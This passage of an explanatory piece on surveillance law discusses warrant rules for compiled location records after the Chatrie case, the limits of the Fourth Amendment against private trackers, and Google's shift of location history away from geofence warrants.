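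Courts could require a warrant whenever police compile a long record of someone's movements, whatever its sources. They would then have to decide how long a record triggers the requirement, a question *Chatrie* left open for phone records. Legislatures could set a fixed period and limit how long camera operators keep footage. Alito suggested in *Jones* that legislation might be the best response to rapid technological change. Neither kind of rule would stop a former partner from compiling the same record. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so stopping a private individual would take laws on stalking or data protection.

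Record keepers can act before courts do. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling in *Chatrie*, it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.
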